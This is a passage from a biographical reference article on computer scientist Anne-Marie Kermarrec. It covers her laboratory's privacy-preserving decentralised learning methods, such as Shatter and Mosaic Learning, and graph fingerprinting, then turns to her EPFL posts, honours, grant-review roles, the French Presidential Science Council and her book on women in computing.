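- Linkability tries to identify the machine behind an anonymous update. The attacker, who is assumed to have every machine's training data, picks the set on which the update makes the smallest errors.

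GOSSPLE's anonymous profiles were open to a similar kind of linking.

The two baselines were Epidemic Learning without any protection and Muffliato, which adds random noise to the parameters before machines share them and then averages them over ten exchanges per training round. Massoulié and Mathieu Even, who co-wrote the Shatter paper, had helped develop Muffliato in 2022.

The hardest test used CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories, spread very unevenly over 100 machines. The uneven split slows learning and helps attackers, because each machine's data are distinctive. The table compares Epidemic Learning with Shatter at 16 virtual nodes per machine and r = 6.

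| Measure on CIFAR-10 | Epidemic Learning | Shatter | Random guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average test accuracy | 51.7% | 55.3% | 10% |
| Membership inference, median score | 88% | 58% | 50% |
| Linkability, success rate | 36.5% | 2.5% | 1% |

The membership score is the chance that the attacker, given one example from the training data and one from outside it, rates the training example as more likely to be a member. Shatter reduced this score almost to the level of guessing and also improved accuracy. Biswas and colleagues attributed the extra accuracy to better mixing, since each machine receives pieces from many more models. Protection was much weaker with two virtual nodes, where the membership score was 83%. In the test with photographs, the reconstructions became increasingly hard to recognise from four virtual nodes upwards.

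Shatter made less difference on other data. With eight virtual nodes, it performed as well as Epidemic Learning at classifying the sentiment of tweets and predicting film ratings. It lowered the membership score for tweets by only 3.4 to 4 points, but there was little room for improvement because the attack scored just 56.1% against unprotected models.

Muffliato had a worse trade-off between privacy and accuracy. With little noise, it learned about as well as Epidemic Learning but was not very effective against membership inference. With more noise, it lost 2.61 points of accuracy on tweets and stopped learning on CIFAR-10 after 12 rounds.

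A simpler alternative is to send only part of the model. When the machines in the photograph test sent only the eighth of their parameters that had changed most, attackers could still reconstruct sensitive content. When the machines sent a random eighth, attackers recovered only blurry images. But on CIFAR-10, sending a single random chunk left accuracy 16.9 points below Epidemic Learning and 19.8 below Shatter, which is why Shatter sends all the chunks by separate routes.

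### Costs and objections

For a model with d parameters, a machine in standard decentralised learning sends dr numbers per round. In Shatter, the machine sends the parameters to its virtual nodes (d), which send them to other virtual nodes (dr), which forward them to their own machines (dr), for a total of d + 2dr. At r = 8, this is a little over twice the standard amount. The number of messages grows much faster. With eight virtual nodes, each machine accounts for 136 messages per round instead of 8, though each message is smaller.

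Shatter is also meant for a closed group, such as hospitals that know one another. Biswas and colleagues assumed that participants do not tamper with the parameters or pool what they receive. If all the other machines colluded against one, its protection would drop to the level Epidemic Learning provides. The finished model may also leak information. Adding noise would give a formal guarantee against such leaks but make the model less accurate.

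Fenoglio, Polverino and colleagues, including Kermarrec's former student Dhasade, objected in *ERIS* (2026) that Shatter more than doubles the traffic and that its machines never compute the exact average a central server would. In ERIS, selected participants each average one piece of the model for everyone and send back the result, which reproduces the server's average exactly without showing any one of them a complete update. Shatter's own calculations agree with the first objection. Its accuracy results do not answer the second, because both of its baselines were also decentralised and did not compute the exact average either.

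### Papers of 2025 and 2026

The laboratory kept working on noise as a defence, although Shatter's results had suggested it was a poor one. With a group in Rennes that included Davide Frey, a co-author since GOSSPLE, it developed Zip-DL, which uses correlated noise, in which the random amounts depend on one another. In *Low-Cost Privacy-Preserving Decentralized Learning*, Biswas, Frey and colleagues (2025) reported that Zip-DL cut the success of membership inference by up to 35% compared with ordinary decentralised learning. They also found it up to 59% more accurate than an existing privacy method when both had to defeat a basic attack completely.

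Shatter's unexpected gain in accuracy led to the question of whether splitting a model is worthwhile even when privacy is not the aim. Biswas, Frey and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Mosaic Learning* with a team from EPFL, Rennes and the University of Copenhagen. Their method divides the model into K fragments and sends each one to its own random set of machines. With K = 1, the method is the same as Epidemic Learning, which they described as spreading information by "an epidemic protocol".

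Mosaic Learning has no virtual nodes, so a machine sends exactly as many parameters as in Epidemic Learning, but the method lacks the anonymity that virtual nodes provide. Across four learning tasks, the average accuracy of the machines' own models was up to 12 percentage points higher than with Epidemic Learning. The large gains came when the machines held very different data, and the two methods did equally well when the data were similar.

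Biswas and colleagues suggested that splitting helps because many of a model's parameters are correlated, so a complete copy from one machine contains a lot of repetition, while pieces from several machines bring in more variety for the same traffic. They could show this only in a simplified setting, where models in simulations with 50 machines and 16 parameters reached agreement faster as K increased. Their general theorem guarantees the same worst-case speed as Epidemic Learning for any K, so the case for splitting still depends mainly on the experiments.

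The laboratory's prize-winning paper *Robust Fingerprinting of Graphs With Fing* (Drosis, Bourrée and colleagues, 2025) proposes a method for proving who owns a graph. A graph is a set of points joined by links, such as a social network, and its owner may want to share it without losing control of copies. Kermarrec and her former student Erwan Le Merrer are among the co-authors.

The usual approach is a watermark, a small hidden change to the graph. *Fast&Fourier* (2025), an earlier paper by four of the same five authors, describes embedding a watermark in a mathematical transform of the table of links. The computation required grows as N² log N for N points, and for ten million points N² alone is 100 trillion. FinG leaves the graph unchanged. The owner computes a characteristic fingerprint from the graph and deposits it in an outside database that records the date. If a copy turns up later,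 the owner extracts the fingerprint again as proof.

Computing a fingerprint for a graph of ten million points takes about four minutes on one processor core. The fingerprint can survive the removal of thousands of links, a small fraction of the roughly ten million that a graph this size needs just to be connected. FinG's security depends on a problem about sums of subsets that is NP-hard, meaning that no known method solves every case efficiently. NP-hardness concerns the worst cases and does not guarantee that a particular fingerprint is hard to attack, so Drosis and colleagues also analysed a wide range of specific attacks.

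The paper won the Best Paper Award at the 2025 International Symposium on Reliable Distributed Systems (SRDS) in Porto. The conference accepted 35 of its 109 submissions, according to INESC TEC's *Researchers from several parts of the world gathered in Porto*.

### Teaching and university offices

Kermarrec teaches two graduate courses at EPFL. One covers systems for managing and analysing large amounts of data. The other is a course on machine-learning systems in which students read, review and present recent research papers.

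She directed the computer science section in 2020 and 2021 and became vice-dean for education in computer science in 2022. EcoCloud named her scientific co-director in 2024.

Her most senior post at EPFL, Associate Vice-President for Doctoral and Lifelong Education, began on 1 January 2025. EPFL's *Special edition* (2024), a staff newsletter, announced her in October 2024 as a member of incoming provost Ambrogio Fasoli's team. EcoCloud's *Congratulations to Anne Marie Kermarrec* (2024) calls the role new, but much of the work already existed. Annalisa Buffa, the previous Associate Vice-President for Postgraduate Education, had led the Doctoral School and helped move the Extension School, which offers continuing education, into a foundation that EPFL shares with the University of Lausanne. EPFL's staff directory lists the Doctoral School under Kermarrec's office. The word "lifelong" in her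 title probably refers to continuing education.

EPFL's *Organisation Chart 2025* (2025) shows her in the post on 1 December 2025. The staff directory still listed her in that office in May 2026, and Euro-Par, a European conference on parallel computing, listed her under the same title among its keynote speakers that year. An entry in EPFL's publications database gives 30 January 2025 as the end of the post, but its unit code appears to stand for postgraduate education, the office's old name, so the entry probably records the renaming of the office. She therefore held the post well into 2026, though these records don't confirm that she still had it at the end of the year.

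## Honours, public offices and published views

The honours that come with a stated reason cite Kermarrec's research on distributed systems, and in one case also her work as an entrepreneur. Apart from research grants, the 2017 innovation prize and awards for particular papers, the main ones are:

| Year | Honour | Awarding body | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2011 | Michel Monpetit Prize | French Academy of Sciences | Advances in distributed computing |
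| 2013 | Member, Informatics section | Academia Europaea | None given |
| 2016 | Fellow | Association for Computing Machinery (ACM) | Contributions to large-scale distributed computing |
| 2019 | Chevalier of the Legion of Honour | French state | Research and entrepreneurship in distributed computing and peer-to-peer systems |
| 2024 | Fellow | ELLIS Society | None given |
| 2024 | Member (joined 2025) | French Academy of Sciences | None given |
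| 2025 | Lifetime Achievement Award | ACM EuroSys | None given |

Kermarrec's curriculum vitae gives the reason for the 2011 prize, IRISA gives the reason for the ACM fellowship, and EPFL gives the reason for the Legion of Honour. Her EPFL staff profile, *Anne-Marie Kermarrec*, lists the honours of 2024 and 2025 without giving reasons.

The same profile gives both 2016 and 2017 as the year of her ACM fellowship. IRISA reported the fellowship on 13 December 2016, and the ACM's magazine printed the list of new fellows in March 2017, which probably explains the two dates.

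Fellow is the ACM's highest grade of membership, limited to about 1% of its members. Colleagues nominate candidates and a committee decides. Existing members also nominate candidates for Academia Europaea, a Europe-wide academy for the sciences and humanities. ELLIS is a European network of machine learning researchers, and its fellowship is the only honour in the table from a body devoted to her laboratory's main field today. Chevalier is the lowest of the five classes of the Legion of Honour, France's highest order.

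The French Academy of Sciences elects its own members, and the president of France confirms the result by decree. Kermarrec was one of eighteen new members, whom the Academy planned to receive formally in June 2025. Petersen writes in *IC Professor appointed to the French Academy of Sciences* that their arrival gave the Academy a majority of women for the first time since its creation in 1666, but this must refer to the eighteen newcomers, since most of the Academy's nearly 300 members are men.

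The EuroSys award came from the association that Kermarrec had helped found in 2004.

### Publication figures in 2024

Her curriculum vitae of 2024 gives these figures:

| Measure | Figure |
|---|---|
| Entries in dblp, a bibliography of computer science | 225 |
| Total citations | 24,448 |
| Citations of the most-cited work | 4,795 |
| Papers with more than 2,000 citations | 3 |
| h-index | 58 |
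| Patents | 7 |

An h-index of 58 means that 58 of her papers had at least 58 citations each. Her three most-cited papers account for at least 8,795 citations, more than a third of her total. The curriculum vitae does not name them, but the most cited is probably the 2003 publish/subscribe survey. dblp lists a conference paper and its later journal version separately, so its 225 entries represent fewer than 225 separate results.

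She also listed four best paper awards, from the conferences OPODIS (2009, for a student paper), ICDCS (2010), WISE (2014) and Middleware (2020). IRISA reported another, from NETYS (2016), for a paper she wrote with Nitin Chiluka and Javier Olivares on finding k nearest neighbours in large datasets. FinG won its prize after she compiled the list.

### Judging other researchers' work

The European Research Council, which had funded GOSSPLE, appointed Kermarrec to its computer science panel for Consolidator Grants in 2013. She served until 2019 and chaired the panel in 2017 and 2019. These grants go to researchers who finished their doctorates roughly seven to twelve years earlier, and are normally worth up to €2 million over five years. The panel rejects most proposals after reading short outlines. It then reads the rest in full with reports from outside specialists, interviews the applicants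 and ranks the proposals. The council funds them in ranked order until the money runs out, so a good proposal can narrowly miss funding.

She was on the ACM Software System Award committee from 2009 to 2014 and chaired it in 2011 and 2014. The award goes to the developers of software with a lasting influence, and earlier winners include the creators of Unix and the World Wide Web. From 2017 to 2020 she was on the ACM committee that judges doctoral dissertations.

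Kermarrec has been an elected member of the Swiss National Science Foundation's National Research Council since 2021. The council's researchers evaluate grant applications and decide which ones to fund.

Computer scientists publish much of their best work at conferences, where a programme committee decides which papers to accept. Kermarrec chaired the committee for Euro-Par in 2007, Middleware in 2011 and, with Christos Kozyrakis, EuroSys in 2022. She was an associate editor of the journals *Computing* and *IEEE Internet Computing* from 2011 to 2021, and sat on the scientific committee of the French Society of Computer Science from 2013 to 2021.

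By 2024 Kermarrec was on the scientific advisory boards of the Swedish research programme WASP, the French telecommunications company Orange, the Portuguese institute INESC TEC and the Luxembourg institute LIST. She has also helped choose computer science professors and researchers for ETH Zurich, the Max Planck institutes, Inria, Chalmers and the university in Lugano.

### The French Presidential Science Council

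Kermarrec's most prominent public appointment was to the Presidential Science Council, which advises the French president. Emmanuel Macron announced it on 7 December 2023. Six months earlier, the Gillet report, a government-commissioned review of French research, had proposed a single high-level science adviser, but the government preferred a group.

According to CNRS's *The new Presidential Council for Science*, Macron wanted a permanent council that would meet at least once a quarter and have "freedom of speech and methods". It would tell the president about emerging scientific issues, warn of what was not working and develop ideas for major new projects independently of existing policy. Macron compared it to the scientific council that had advised the government during the Covid-19 crisis, but the new one would cover all of science. The first twelve members included the physicist Alain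 Aspect and the economist Jean Tirole, both Nobel laureates, as well as a historian, a philosopher and a sociologist.

Claire Mathieu, a specialist in algorithms, was the only computer scientist among the twelve. In an interview in CNRS Mathematics' *Mathematics in the Presidential Science Council*, she said she hoped that science would inform political decisions and that scientists would become less suspicious of decisions that also rested on other legitimate considerations. She resigned on 21 December 2023, two weeks after the announcement, because she disagreed with the government's immigration bill, which parliament had just passed, and not because of how the Council worked.

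Kermarrec joined the council in 2024 and described herself as "a representative of computer science in this body". She may have taken Mathieu's seat, although neither CNRS nor EPFL said so. The marine biologist Françoise Gaill and Thomas Ebbesen of the University of Strasbourg also joined after the first announcement. These three additions and Mathieu's departure brought the original twelve members to fourteen, which matches the number in the University of Strasbourg's *Thomas Ebbesen has been appointed to the Presidential Science Council*.

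In June 2024 Petersen published a statement by Kermarrec on the appointment. Kermarrec called Macron's determination to put science at the centre of political strategy "excellent news". She valued the Council because it could make the president aware of pressing scientific questions and because it was a "unique opportunity to discuss the future of the scientific research in France". She also said that science mattered more and more to society, and named artificial intelligence, cybersecurity and digital sovereignty as the areas that particularly concerned her as a computer scientist. Digital sovereignty usually means a country's ability to control the data and technology it depends on.

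Her case for the Council is that scientists who can speak directly to a president have a better chance of influencing decisions. SNESUP-FSU, a union of university teachers and researchers, had already questioned this on the day Macron announced the Council. In *La recherche et l'innovation ne peuvent pas être le domaine réservé* (2023), it asked whether the Council would serve only to legitimise decisions that the executive had already taken. The union was especially worried that members would have to keep their discussions confidential, since science depends on openness and on argument between specialists in the same discipline.

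The union also accused Macron of confusing research with innovation, and innovation with breakthrough technology, at the expense of basic research. It argued that French research needed money more than another "comité Théodule", a French expression for a pointless committee. France was spending 2.2% of its gross domestic product on research, and the union wanted at least 3%. It also thought research policy should be set by researchers and by academic bodies that include elected members, whereas the president had chosen the new Council's members himself.

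The union did not mention that advisers who are supposed to report failures may be franker when their advice is confidential. But confidentiality prevents outsiders from learning whether the president asked for advice before or after making up his mind, which was the union's main concern. Kermarrec's statement six months later did not discuss confidentiality or the union's other objections.

The announcement was also part of a wider reform of research that Macron wanted to carry out within eighteen months. The Société Chimique de France printed a response from the biologist Patrick Lemaire, president of an association of French learned societies, under a headline calling a research "revolution" in that time unrealistic.

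Little is publicly documented about what the Council has done since. CNRS, EPFL and the University of Strasbourg described its tasks and members, but not any advice it gave or decision it changed. It is also unclear whether the Council was still active in late 2026. Kermarrec's biography for the 2026 Euro-Par conference, *Anne-Marie Kermarrec*, does not mention it, but this is weak evidence because the short text also omits her seat on the Swiss National Research Council.

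### Women in computing

Kermarrec has written most fully for the general public about the shortage of women in her field. Odile Jacob published her 240-page book *Numérique, compter avec les femmes* in February 2021. The title, roughly "Digital technology: reckoning with women", plays on two meanings of *compter avec*, "to count with" and "to reckon with". Three weeks later, on International Women's Day, Inria published an article about her commitment to diversity in computing.

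The book draws on her experience in universities and business. In a passage that the Wikipedia article *Anne-Marie Kermarrec* quotes, she described its subjects as ranging from "the small number of women Nobel laureates" to "biases in AI" and "sex robots".

She summarised her argument in May 2021 for an online seminar, in an abstract printed in Institut Émilie du Châtelet's *Sexe et genre* (2021). Digital technology was now part of every area of life, even more so since the pandemic, yet computing was doing particularly badly on equality between women and men. Kermarrec identified three problems:

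- Too few young women choose to study computing after school.
- Few of those who make a career in it get past the glass ceiling, the informal barrier that keeps women out of senior posts.
- The field still suffers from stereotypes with deep roots in society.

Fairer promotion will do little to raise the overall number of women if the main problem is that few girls choose the subject, and recruiting more students will not be enough if women leave or remain in junior posts. Stereotypes could contribute to both problems by affecting what girls choose to study and how employers later judge women.

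Figures from her former laboratory's gender-equality committee support the first point and partly support the second. Siegel, Maumet and colleagues (2023), in *Gender-equality committee at IRISA and Inria Rennes center, France*, reported these national statistics for computer and information sciences in 2021:

| Research staff in France | Women | Masculine advantage index |
|---|---|---|
| Universities | 23% | 1.56 |
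| CNRS and Inria | 19% | 1.05 |

French research institutions generally calculate the masculine advantage index by dividing the share of men who hold a senior rank by the share of women who do. A value of 1 means the two shares are equal. With an index of 1.56, if 25% of women in university computing held a senior rank, 39% of men would.

Women were therefore scarce in both groups, but the gap in seniority was large only in the universities. At CNRS and Inria, women with permanent research posts were almost as likely as men to hold senior ones. In Rennes, where Kermarrec had worked for more than a decade, women made up 20% of the permanent scientific staff. The index there fell from 1.50 in 2018 to 1.25 in 2021.

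These numbers do not show what causes the gap, since a difference in age or length of service between male and female staff could produce an index above 1 even if promotion were fair. The numbers also cover only research careers in France, whereas Kermarrec was writing about the whole digital sector, including companies.

In her abstract, she promised portraits of pioneering women in computing and some ideas for speeding up change, but did not say what those ideas were. She was also modest about the remedies in the book, offering "some outlines of solutions, when I have any, because that isn't magic either".

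Kermarrec named bias in AI as one of the book's subjects, but her position on it is harder to establish from these summaries. The term usually refers to systems that treat groups of people differently without good reason, for instance because they learned from records of past discrimination. Neither the abstract nor the quoted passage includes her views on the causes of such bias or on what to do about it.

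### AI, privacy and digital trust

Kermarrec's short public statements on AI and digital trust leave most policy questions open. In 2024 she named AI, cybersecurity and digital sovereignty as important subjects for the Presidential Science Council, but did not say what France should do about them. Her 2009 and 2017 remarks on privacy were about recommenders and predate the new questions chatbots raised about personal data and public trust.

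There is little to add from 2025 and 2026. Kermarrec was a keynote speaker at Euro-Par in 2026, but the conference's page about her contains only a biography, with no title or summary of the talk.
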